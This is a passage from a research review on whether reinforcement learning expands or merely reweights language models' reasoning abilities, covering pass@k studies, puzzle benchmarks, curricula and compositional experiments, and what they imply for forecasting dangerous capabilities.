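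That conclusion is too strong for the test, which used only two problems and measured perplexity, an average over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution, about the length of the ones the paper prints, depends on one step that the base model would take once in a million times. That step adds 13.8 to the total negative log probability, or 0.0138 per token, which raises the perplexity by 1.4%. The base model would almost never write such a solution, yet it would count as typical under the test. For short mathematics problems, the lists of solved questions are better evidence because they show that the base model reached the answer.

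### Why the model's reach shrinks

Ideal reweighting never lowers pass@k, so something else must have made the trained models lose problems.

One possible reason the trained model falls behind the base model over many attempts is that its answers vary less, so repeated attempts bring fewer new ideas. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but stayed behind. They also tried a weak penalty for drifting from the base model, meant to preserve what the base model could do. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

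Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute the losses to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem lowers the chance of solving another. To first order, training on an answer to problem A changes the log probability of a solution to problem B by the learning rate times the reward signal for A times a measure of how similarly the probabilities of the two answers depend on the weights. To approximate this effect, they collected four base-model answers to each training prompt and tracked the probability the model assigned to them during training. The correct answers became steadily less probable, and larger drops went with larger losses in pass@128 across four sets of test problems.

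Training tended to improve performance on problems where the base model already gave correct solutions high probability, and to worsen performance where it gave them low probability. Nguyen and colleagues call this winner-take-all. It happens because the model learns from its own attempts. A rare success seldom appears in a batch, and the failures around it push probability towards other common answers, right or wrong. If whole capabilities behaved like single problems, training would preserve their order and widen the gaps between them.

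One of their examples goes the other way. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Language worked better at first on the training problems, so the model used code less and less. Code had been the better method on Minerva, and the model got worse at the problems it used to solve that way. Training on one kind of problem therefore added no new ability and made the model less likely to use one that mattered more on another kind.

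Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and replaced the usual drift penalty with one that penalizes the model for forgetting answers the base model gave. They tested three small models on four sets of problems at the largest k. After standard training, the model did worse than its starting version in ten of the 12 comparisons. After the modified training, it did better in nine. So the shrinkage comes from a common way of doing reinforcement learning, and a developer can largely avoid it. These averages don't show whether a trained model can solve problems that its starting version practically never solves.

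The most extreme narrowing comes from models trained without any correct answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the test questions, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Before training, the model solved 7% of the 2024 AIME questions on an average attempt and 23% at least once in 16 attempts. Afterwards both figures were 6.7%, or two questions out of 30. The model had settled on one answer to each question, so 16 attempts solved no more questions than one.

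### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked answers, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, the developer's instruction-tuned version, the reinforcement-trained Oat-Zero, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning. The distilled model scored clearly above the base model at every k, whereas reinforcement learning had raised the curve at small k and lowered it at large k.

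A base model's pass@k can forecast only what the model can reach by training on its own attempts. Someone who has the weights and can also collect answers from a stronger system can train the model on those answers to go beyond that limit.

### Evidence from inside the network

While all of this evidence comes from the answers, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers (1,536 in the model used here). A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite such a list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call the entries features because many respond to something recognisable, such as a line break or an arithmetic sign.

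The study built a single dictionary of 12,288 features from the activity of the starting model and all its later versions, so the researchers could follow the same feature through 600 steps of reinforcement learning. If they had trained a new dictionary for each stage, feature 500 in one would not correspond to feature 500 in another. The starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already had some post-training.

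The changes were small and gradual, and concentrated in about ten features near the network's output. The features that grew stronger responded to paragraph breaks, step boundaries, arithmetic signs and mathematical formatting. Those that weakened related more to the content of the problem, such as its objects and units.

The researchers then scored the answers in two ways. The strict score, which matched the training reward, required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper. The lenient score accepted a correct answer in any form. Over the 600 steps, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The lenient score rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is well within the margin of error. The model had mostly learned to use the wrapper for answers it could already find. Strengthening the same features in the starting model, without any training, gave 19.2% strict and 33.3% lenient. Strengthening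 random directions did not have this effect.

When the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps with a constant learning rate, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which a change of format can't explain. They also identified a group of features that the model seems to need for arithmetic. Switching these off in the trained model cut its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a group of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Switching the arithmetic features on in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points that training had added. The activity of these features faded as the starting model wrote its answer but continued in the trained model. Here reinforcement learning seems to have gone beyond changing the format and taught the model to sustain a computation it could already begin, rather than a new skill.

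A feature comparison can readily show that an old feature changed, but it is weak evidence that no new one appeared. The dictionary left about half of the variation in the network's activity unexplained, and a new representation could be in that half. The main measurements come from the last token of the question, before the model has begun to answer. The same formatting pattern appeared at 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the experiments that switched features off gave no clear result at those sizes. The paper also describes a synthetic test, using features known in advance, of whether the method can detect a new one, but it reports no results.

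### What pass@k leaves out

Failure in a few attempts is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. In the fixed-dictionary study, the mathematics model seemed to gain the ability to solve 29 problems through reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Its pass@8 on these problems was only 0.78, so a tester who stopped at eight attempts would have classed about six of them as beyond the base model and credited reinforcement learning with creating the ability to solve them. The 29 problems are also an easy test of the reweighting view, because the base model already succeeded in almost a quarter of its attempts on them.

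Successes at large k may take more attempts than anyone would make. The choice of k can also decide which of two capabilities looks stronger. Suppose that in one area a model solves 30% of the problems on half its attempts and never solves the rest. In another area, it solves every problem on 2% of its attempts. At k = 1 the first area leads 15% to 2%, and at k = 128 the second leads 92% to 30%. Both rankings are correct, but the one at k = 1 shows where the model is useful now, and the one at k = 128 shows where training has the most successes to build on.

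Training in these studies also left much of that potential unused. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A high pass@256 shows room for improvement, but using it to forecast the trained model's everyday performance would have given a large overestimate.

Small models and short training runs also limit the evidence. The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had between 1.5 and 8 billion. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps. Raising the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, and they leave open whether more training would let the trained model overtake the base model. Nguyen and colleagues note that other researchers attribute the shrinkage to too little training. Their own runs make that less convincing, since coverage fell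 below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. But a trend over one short run is weak evidence of what would happen in a run many times longer on a much larger model, and results from longer runs would be a better test.

### Does the base model's ranking survive training?

A safety team would like to rank capabilities by how often the base model succeeds, then assume that training unlocks them in that order. None of these studies was designed to test that assumption, but their scores allow a rough check. Nguyen and colleagues report pass@1 on four sets of problems, before and after standard reinforcement learning.

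| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 58.8% → 72.7% | 59.7% → 80.4% | 26.6% → 54.1% |
| Minerva | 16.8% → 24.0% | 11.6% → 29.4% | 8.3% → 15.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.7% → 15.2% | 16.9% → 28.0% | 3.5% → 11.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.5% → 8.5% | 7.0% → 14.1% | 0.3% → 0.4% |

Comparing each model's scores on the four tests gives 18 pairs across the three models. In 17 of them, the test with the higher score before training also had the higher score afterwards. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 5 points lower on Minerva than on AIME 2024 before training and slightly higher afterwards. Its odds of success on those two tests initially differed by a factor of about 1.6, the smallest difference among the 18 pairs. This fits the theoretical expectation that a twofold difference in base rates is a weak predictor of the order.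 The results are only mild evidence that pretraining fixes the order, because all four tests measure mathematics or something close to it, and a single skill could be raising all the scores.

The base models' results at the largest k predicted the order after training less well. They ranked AIME 2024 above Minerva for all three models, but after training all three did better on Minerva at a single attempt. The comparison is not quite fair, because Nguyen and colleagues used a different k for the AIME sets. Still, a ranking by pass@k means little unless every capability gets the same number of attempts on tests that are equally hard to guess.

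The size of the gap is less stable than the order. In one experiment, the fixed-dictionary study tested a small model on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.6% | 36.0% | 3.6 | 0.15 |
| Base model with worked examples | 74.8% | 45.2% | 29.6 | 1.28 |
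| After reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 61.4% | 14.6 | 0.69 |

GSM8K stays ahead in every row. In both points and log-odds, reinforcement learning widened the gap relative to the plain base model but narrowed it relative to the same base model given a few examples. Anyone who reports that elicitation compressed a capability gap therefore has to say how hard they tried to elicit the base model first. Yue and colleagues left out worked examples to keep the two models' prompts the same, which probably lowered their base-model scores at k = 1.

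If the pattern held for dangerous tasks, a developer could sample its base model before any post-training and learn which threshold to prepare for first. Counting successes would be the hard part. A program can check a thousand attempts at a hacking exercise overnight, but checking protocols for growing a pathogen would take experts or a laboratory. The developer could check a few dozen of those at best, which is too few to place a rare capability in the order.

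## Tasks the starting model never solves

Some tasks are so hard for a model that it fails every attempt a tester can practically run. Sampling gives all these tasks a success rate of zero, so it cannot rank them by difficulty, and reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has no successes to reinforce. Developers can get around this by rewarding partly correct attempts or by training on easier tasks first. Both methods have taken small models from no successes to high scores on artificial problems, but both have also failed on problems that look only slightly different.

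### Why failures alone teach nothing

Most of the studies below use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's score with the average for all rollouts on the same problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* calculates the resulting weights. If three of 16 rollouts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +2.1 and each failure about −0.5. If all the rollouts fail or all succeed, every weight is zero.

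Only groups with both successes and failures are useful. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts is mixed is 1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16. That is almost 100% when the model succeeds half the time, 1.6% when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and 0.0016% when it succeeds once in a million. A problem that a model "never" solves in these studies could still be within reach, since by the paper's calculation even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

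A faulty checker can also produce a score of zero. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide organised around failed training runs, lists the program that extracts the model's answer among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

### A puzzle language that no model had seen

Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a set of programming problems, to find out whether training can teach a model to solve tasks it never solves at the start. Their main experiment adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots that each carry a strip of coloured tape. One type of machine removes the colour at the front of the strip and routes the robot by that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. Solutions to the original game survived only as pictures on old websites. Sun and colleagues invented a small text language for describing factories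 and wrote new puzzles in it, so the pretraining text could not contain the answers. The prompt explains the whole language and gives one worked example.

In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. The 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles differed in the sequence to find. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. Over the 100 test puzzles, that would make 12,800 failures, enough to put the average success rate below about 1 in 4,300 with 95% confidence.

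Sun and colleagues first trained the model with a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test case and 0 for anything else, and it made no progress. They then rewarded each program with the share of test cases it passed, so that better failures scored higher than worse ones. The model improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They continued training this model with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. Then the rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

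The success rate during the plateau was low but not zero. With 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.1% gives at least one success in about half of all steps. The long wait and steep rise match the 1/p estimate for a task with a small nonzero success rate.

One published pair of answers suggests that training taught the model to carry out a method it could already describe. When the starting model tried to find blue-red-red-red, it proposed the right plan, a machine that tracks how much of the sequence it has matched. But its program rejected any tape that began with red and gave up at the first mismatch. The trained model used the same plan, and its program returned to the correct earlier stage after a mismatch and kept scanning. In this example, the starting model's effective support included the idea but no working programs.

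This result seems to conflict with the shrinking reach that Yue and colleagues measured, but a difference in the training problems could explain it. After 550 steps of 48 prompts, the DELTA model had seen each training puzzle about 36 times, not much more than the 29 times in Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH run. However, one method solves all 742 DELTA puzzles, so a success on any of them helps with the rest. In a mixed collection of olympiad problems, a rare success on one may help with few others. Sun and colleagues add that averages over mixed collections hide results on the hardest problems, and they recommend separately tracking the problems that the starting model never solves.

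A 14-billion-parameter model from another developer showed the same plateau and jump when trained on HAS. The 4-billion-parameter model also showed them on REGEX, a family of puzzles about matching more complicated patterns, although its performance collapsed when training continued after it had succeeded. Feeding successful answers back into later training made the jump come earlier but slowed the final improvement. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable.

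The same recipe failed on PREPEND, a family in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and stalled, and no program passed every test at any point in training. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the model and the difficulty of the puzzles. Judging by the rules of the game, a more specific reason may be that partial solutions pass almost no tests. Machines can add colours only to the end, so a solution has to add a marker and the new colours there, then move the original colours one by one from front to back until the marker reaches the front. A program without this trick gets nearly every tape wrong. In HAS, a program that finds the sequence only at the start of a tape already passes some of the tests, and each repair lets it pass more.

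This model started with a 0% success rate on both HAS and PREPEND, and the same training raised HAS to 100% but left PREPEND at 0%. The starting success rates could not have predicted this difference, but stronger models' scores did in this one comparison. Sun and colleagues had already graded the task families by the average scores of four well-known models, which put HAS in the "easy" group and PREPEND in the "medium" group.

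DELTA is weaker evidence about pretraining than about reinforcement learning. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate how much pretraining and earlier post-training each contributed to its near-success. Sun and colleagues also designed the puzzles so that a program could score partial solutions, and they decided when to switch rewards. The experiment shows that a model can later master a task it repeatedly failed in sampling, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens without such preparation.

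The paper also describes earlier evidence for the expansion view from ProRL, a study of prolonged training. According to Sun and colleagues, ProRL expanded what a model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles that the base model handled badly. They consider much of this type of evidence hard to interpret because large, mixed training sets make it difficult to isolate how the model found a new strategy.

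### How far the learned skill carries

Sun and colleagues used a different task, BouncingSim, to test whether what a model learns from one family of puzzles is useful outside it. In BouncingSim, the model writes a program that predicts where an object will be after bouncing inside a polygon. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 6,000 problems from six families, such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The model could already solve some of these, so they skipped the warm-up and trained for 300 steps with the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs jumped to about 70% near step 200.

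| Test problems | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
| Two trained features combined in one scene | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | near 0% |

The model rarely solved any of the harder or combined problems before training. Its success on combined scenes after training is impressive, but Sun and colleagues point out that a programmer can often merge two simulation modules without inventing anything. The problems in the last row, they say, required a different kind of solution, based on regularities the model had not met in training, and its score there stayed near zero.

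These tests don't show how far a skill transfers when the model starts with a score of zero, because its starting score on BouncingSim was above zero. The results suggest that training on one task can improve performance on a neighbouring task that needs the same method without improving performance on one that needs a new method. A safety team that based its forecasts only on the tasks in the training set would miss the improvement on the neighbouring task.

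### Easier tasks as stepping stones

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a simpler puzzle that gives no partial credit in its basic form. The model gets a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write out the path from the centre to a named end point. In the hard version, ten branches of ten nodes each leave the centre. A model that picked a branch at random and wrote it out correctly would be right one time in ten, so a score of zero suggests that the model could not follow a branch reliably.

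Prakash and Buvanesh started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and tried ordinary reinforcement learning and three methods that are supposed to help when successes are rare. Two of these, VinePPO and Progress Rewards, give credit to single steps, and the third encourages varied answers so that at least one might succeed. All four methods failed completely on the hard graphs but worked on small graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20%.

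Step-by-step credit failed here but worked in DELTA because it came from a different source. VinePPO judges a step by completing the attempt several times from just before and just after it, then comparing the success rates. If no completion succeeds, both rates are zero and so is the credit. Progress Rewards uses another model's completions instead. When Prakash and Buvanesh supplied helpers that could already solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs, about half or more of the steps earned some credit, but the trained model's answers degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the helpers were too unlike the model in training. DELTA uses test cases to score a failed program directly, so it can give credit even if no model has solved the task.

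Adding easier graphs to the training data worked, with no change to the algorithm, provided the easier graphs were of the right type.

| Training data | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| Hard graphs only | 0% |
| Hard graphs and graphs with 5 branches of 2 nodes | no useful progress |
| Hard graphs and graphs with 2 branches of 5 nodes | no useful progress |
| Graphs with 5 branches of 5 nodes only | about 65% |
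| Hard graphs and graphs with 5 branches of 5 nodes | about 85% |
| All four types in equal shares | learned to solve them |

The unsuccessful mixtures taught habits that did not carry over to the harder problems. When the easy problems had two branches, the model learned to explore two and then commit to an answer. When they had two-node branches, it learned to look up a connection and never had to go back and try another branch. In both cases, the training reward stalled near 0.5 because the model had mastered only the easy half of the data.

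Training on graphs with five branches of five nodes taught the model to follow a branch to the end, return and try the next one, which is what the hard graphs require. A hypothetical example shows why learning this on short paths is enough. Suppose the model takes each step along a branch correctly 30% of the time. It completes a five-step path about once in 400 attempts and a ten-step path about once in 170,000, so ordinary training will find successes only on the short paths. If that training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the success rate on ten-step paths rises to 60% before the model has trained on any of them.

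The 65% result is a measured case of the transfer that the reweighting formula leaves out. The model went from never solving the task to solving it most of the time, without training on the task itself. If a developer had been monitoring the hard graphs as a warning sign, the model would have crossed the threshold while training on something else. The study covers one small model and one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result holds for mathematics or programming. Their remedy also requires an easy version of the task that the model can already solve sometimes.

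Sun and colleagues found that success in Manufactoria also depended on the right stepping stone. They trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. After REGEX, which also involves finding patterns, the model almost mastered HAS. After COMPR, which treats the colours as digits and compares numbers, its score on HAS stayed low. Difficulty alone therefore does not identify a useful stepping stone, and some target tasks may not have one. A developer with many related tasks can avoid choosing among them by mixing them all in, as Prakash and Buvanesh did in their last experiment.

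### A curriculum with a teacher

The curriculum study moved from puzzles to school and competition mathematics. It trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at least three of them already post-trained, for three rounds each. In each round, the model first made 256 attempts at each of roughly 1,950 training problems, repeated with three random seeds, and the researchers sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A stronger model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve, and the researchers fine-tuned that model on the solutions. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to include enough solvable ones to give a signal.

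On average over three test sets, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points compared with the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The curriculum's average gain was about 12 points on AIME 2024, 11 on AIME 2025 and 5 on MATH500, where most of the starting models had little room to improve. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so 12 points is between three and four questions. The scores are based only on final answers, so some of the AIME successes may be lucky guesses.

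The gains were uneven. The curriculum raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 73.6% to 88.0%, while ordinary training lowered it to 55.4%. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary training beat the curriculum on two of the three test sets. The trained models also solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, but some of the study's counts of unsolved problems are inconsistent with its reported pass rates. The starting models would probably have solved some of those 226 in a second round of sampling. A problem that a model solves in 0.5% of attempts has a 28% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 attempts and a 72% chance of being solved at least once in the next.

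The remaining gains can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. Each model also learned from between 60 and 103 teacher solutions over the three rounds, and the study does not separate their effect from that of the curriculum. That is far fewer than the usual collections of worked answers, but Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can extend the range of problems a model solves. The study's result supports the view that a modest amount of outside help can let a model learn from problems it had failed, but it does not show that reinforcement learning alone expands what a model can do on real mathematics.

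### Which dangerous tasks have a ladder

For some tasks, it is easier than for others to create partial rewards or easier versions that lead up to the full task. Programming is the easiest because each test passed can earn a small reward. Sun and colleagues expect the method to extend to mathematics and science wherever scoring rubrics, step checkers, proof software or simulators can give detailed feedback.

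Developers can give partial credit without hand-written test cases. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 64 times in a row. A copy of the same model graded the progress of each failed attempt from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a written reference solution, which the model in training never saw. They report that this prepared the model for ordinary reinforcement learning better than imitating the solutions did. For long tasks, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) also bases partial credit on a reference example of each task. It warns that rewarding logically correct steps may not lead to the best results, because correct steps do not always lead to success.

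A model may also be able to write some of the practice problems that lead up to a hard task. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) have one model write practice problems for another and reward the first when the second improves on hard mathematics problems that had no successes in 128 attempts. This approach still needs an automatic check on the hard problems to measure improvement.

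Among dangerous capabilities, cyberattack has the most natural progression from easy to hard tasks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a player breaks into a practice computer system and retrieves a hidden string, which a program can check immediately. These exercises range from beginner to expert level, and an organiser can hide several strings along one route to reward each stage. They also draw on programming skills, which developers already train for commercial reasons, so a model may get better at hacking even if nobody trains it to hack.

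Laboratory work mostly lacks these advantages. An experiment can take days, uses up materials, and may fail without revealing which step went wrong. A program can score answers to written biology questions, and a judge model can compare a written plan with a known one, but neither establishes that the work would succeed in the lab. A model could learn to answer progressively harder written questions and still be of little help with the practical skills needed to make a biological weapon.

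Rewarding each step can therefore reverse the order implied by the base model's success rates. Suppose a hacking task is like the earlier three-step task, with a 1% chance of success at each step, so that rewarding each step cuts the attempts needed from a million to about 300. A laboratory task that the base model would complete once in 10,000 attempts is initially 100 times more likely to succeed. But if only its final result earns a reward, it still takes about 10,000 attempts, so the model learns the hacking task first.

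Pretraining still affects the result in this example because it gave the model its 1% success rate on each step. If the model never succeeded at one step, and no easier exercise taught that step, rewards for the other two would not be enough for it to complete the task. Whether reinforcement learning can teach a step that pretraining left out altogether is a separate question.

A safety team can sample the base model on the full dangerous task and also on its intermediate steps and easier versions, where successes are common enough to count. The team would then have to judge which of the easier tasks share a method with the dangerous one. In the graph and Manufactoria experiments, some tasks that looked like reasonable stepping stones did not help the model learn the harder task, and the researchers found out which ones only by training on them.

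## Whether reinforcement learning can combine skills or supply missing ones

A model that fails every attempt at a long task may lack one of the steps, or it may be able to do every step but fail to combine them. Both cases produce a score of zero, so several research groups have run experiments that control what the model can do before reinforcement learning begins. They invent small operations, teach them to a model separately, withhold problems that combine them, and then apply reinforcement learning. In these experiments, reinforcement learning often taught a model to combine operations it already had, provided the model sometimes got a combination right by itself. None of the experiments gives good evidence that reinforcement learning supplied an operation the model lacked.

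### Twenty-five invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function's definition and had it work out the output on sample strings. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct worked answers, so it had to memorise what each function did because it never saw the definitions again.

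A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies a function to the output of another, and so on up to Level 6. The researchers split the functions into two sets, trained the model on problems from one, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other.

Reinforcement learning on single functions brought the Level 1 score to about 90% but left Level 2 below 25% and Levels 3 to 6 near zero. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, rewarding only correct final answers, raised Level 2 to 64%. It also raised Level 3 from 5% to around 30% and Level 4 from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two functions at once. Level 3 stayed ahead of Level 4. The gap between them grew from 4 to 15 percentage points but shrank in log-odds from about 1.7 to 0.9.

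The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on the string functions, a model that had separately learned the basic Countdown skills solved 35% of the Level 3 puzzles without training on combined ones.

Yuan and colleagues use these results to reinterpret the crossing pass@k curves that Yue and colleagues found. In their own tests, the starting model caught up with the trained model when given many attempts at problems it already handled well, but not at harder combinations. Like Sun and colleagues, they think averages over problems of mixed difficulty hide gains on the hardest ones.

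However, the experiment is a fairly easy test. The researchers withheld combinations of their own functions, but Llama's pretraining text surely included a lot of code with nested function calls. The starting model also had some success with combinations. If it solved each Level 3 problem in 5% of attempts, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 56% of the time, and the pairs it trained on should have been easier.

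### Why copying correct answers falls short

Yuan and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same pairs by rejection fine-tuning, which collects the model's own correct answers and trains it to predict them token by token. This copy reached only 15% on Level 2 and never passed 2.6% on Level 3. Both methods start from the model's own attempts at the same problems, so the difference in results probably comes from how they use those attempts.

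Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*) studied this difference with a small model pretrained from scratch on an invented grammar, which let them check every step it took. In the grammar, certain strings shrink to a single letter. In post-training, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter, and the reward depended on the format and the final letter. Solving the hardest problems one step at a time would have exceeded the 256-token limit. The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

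The trained model had learned shortcuts. If ae shrinks to c and bc shrinks to a, then bae takes two steps to become a, but the model learned to replace bae with a directly. The pretraining data contained only single steps. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, once the model had become more reliable at single steps, and it then reused the shortcuts across problems. The length limit explains part of the starting model's failure, because its step-by-step solutions would have been too long even if correct.

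Rejection fine-tuning mostly produced invalid shortcuts because it copies successful attempts whole, including any bad step that happened not to spoil the answer. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and nine failures. Rejection fine-tuning reinforces the step because it appears in a quarter of the answers it copies, while GRPO weakens it because it is three times as common among failures as among successes.

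Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar expansion when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. In the grammar experiment, 60% of the training problems were of the easiest kind, and the pretrained model could already solve half of the easiest test problems within 64 attempts, so the algorithm had complete successes to learn from, as in the string experiment.

### When no combination succeeds

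In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) varied how often a model succeeded before reinforcement learning. The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. For example, applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem asks for two to four operations, including both F and G. A checker requires every intermediate string to be right, so a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass.

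Qu fine-tuned three small models on different sets of worked examples and tested each version on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts per problem. Qu then trained every version with the same 150 reinforcement learning updates, repeated three times with different random seeds. For each model, the table gives pass@64 before reinforcement learning and pass@1 after.

| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B: pass@64 before | pass@1 after | Gemma-3-1B: pass@64 before | pass@1 after | Qwen2.5-1.5B: pass@64 before | pass@1 after |
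|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 23.4% | 9.3% | 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0% | 45.2% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 53.3% | 86.8% |

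The models that had learned only F stayed at zero and did not learn G through reinforcement learning, even though G is trivial arithmetic. The models that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly but never combined them correctly in 9,600 attempts, and two of the three still scored zero after reinforcement learning.

Gemma was the exception. Qu later found in its training logs that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If each of the six gave one success, the rate was about one in 21,000 attempts, and a test of 9,600 attempts would produce no successes about 64% of the time. A tester would therefore have found the three models equally incapable before training, but Gemma was far ahead afterwards. Qu gives this count only for Gemma, so the two Qwen models may also have had rare successes and failed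 to learn from them.

A few hundred worked examples combining F and G changed the outcome for all three models. One hundred were enough for a model that had already learned both operations but did not help a model that had learned only F, so learning G separately had helped even where that alone produced no successes. The models that had learned F and then seen 300 combined examples still scored about zero on G alone, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions.

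### The three regimes

Qu proposes measuring two things about a model before post-training. The first is its effective support on the task, meaning how often it produces complete solutions within a feasible number of attempts. The second is how reliably it performs each primitive skill when a tester supplies the correct input and names the operation. Qu uses the weakest step's score, because one unreliable step can block the whole chain. Together the two measurements define three regimes.

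In the amplification regime, the model can do the steps and sometimes produces complete solutions. Reinforcement learning makes those solutions more frequent, which raises success on a single attempt more than success over many attempts. For example, the pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B with both operations and 300 combinations rose from 75% to 99%, while its pass@64 rose only from 89% to 100%. Qu also places Yue and colleagues' pass@k results in this regime.

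In the composition-limited regime, the model can do the steps but almost never completes the chain. Rewarding final answers may have no effect, as with the two Qwen models, or the model may learn from a few rare successes, as with Gemma. Worked examples of combining the steps, easier problems, and credit for partial progress can all help. The partial rewards in DELTA helped in much the same way.

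In the acquisition-limited regime, the model lacks at least one step, so it needs further pretraining, fine-tuning or answers from a stronger model before reinforcement learning can help much.

The borders between the regimes depend on the sampling budget, and Qu has no principled rule for placing them. Qu also concedes that the experiments do not show whether the step scores predict anything that the rate of complete solutions does not. Some models could use G only inside combinations, so a test of single steps would have wrongly classed G as missing.

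### Separate training that did not add up

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a less hopeful conclusion than Yuan and colleagues. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an arithmetic with 11 scrambled symbols. The model had to calculate a result from a starting value in some problems and recover the starting value from the result in others. They then chained several of these problems so that each answer fed into the next.

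Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains if the fine-tuning data included chains of two parts. Without two-part examples it brought none, although the model could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends composition but does not teach it from scratch, which they say is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

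Another of their experiments tested what happens when a model lacks a whole method. Some models learned only to apply the operations in order, others learned only to undo them from the end, and a third group learned both and chose between them at random.

| Method in the fine-tuning data | Finding an unknown start: before → after | Calculating a result: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| In order only | 10.7% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 99.3% |
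| Undoing only | 38.9% → 96.0% | 11.9% → 11.6% |
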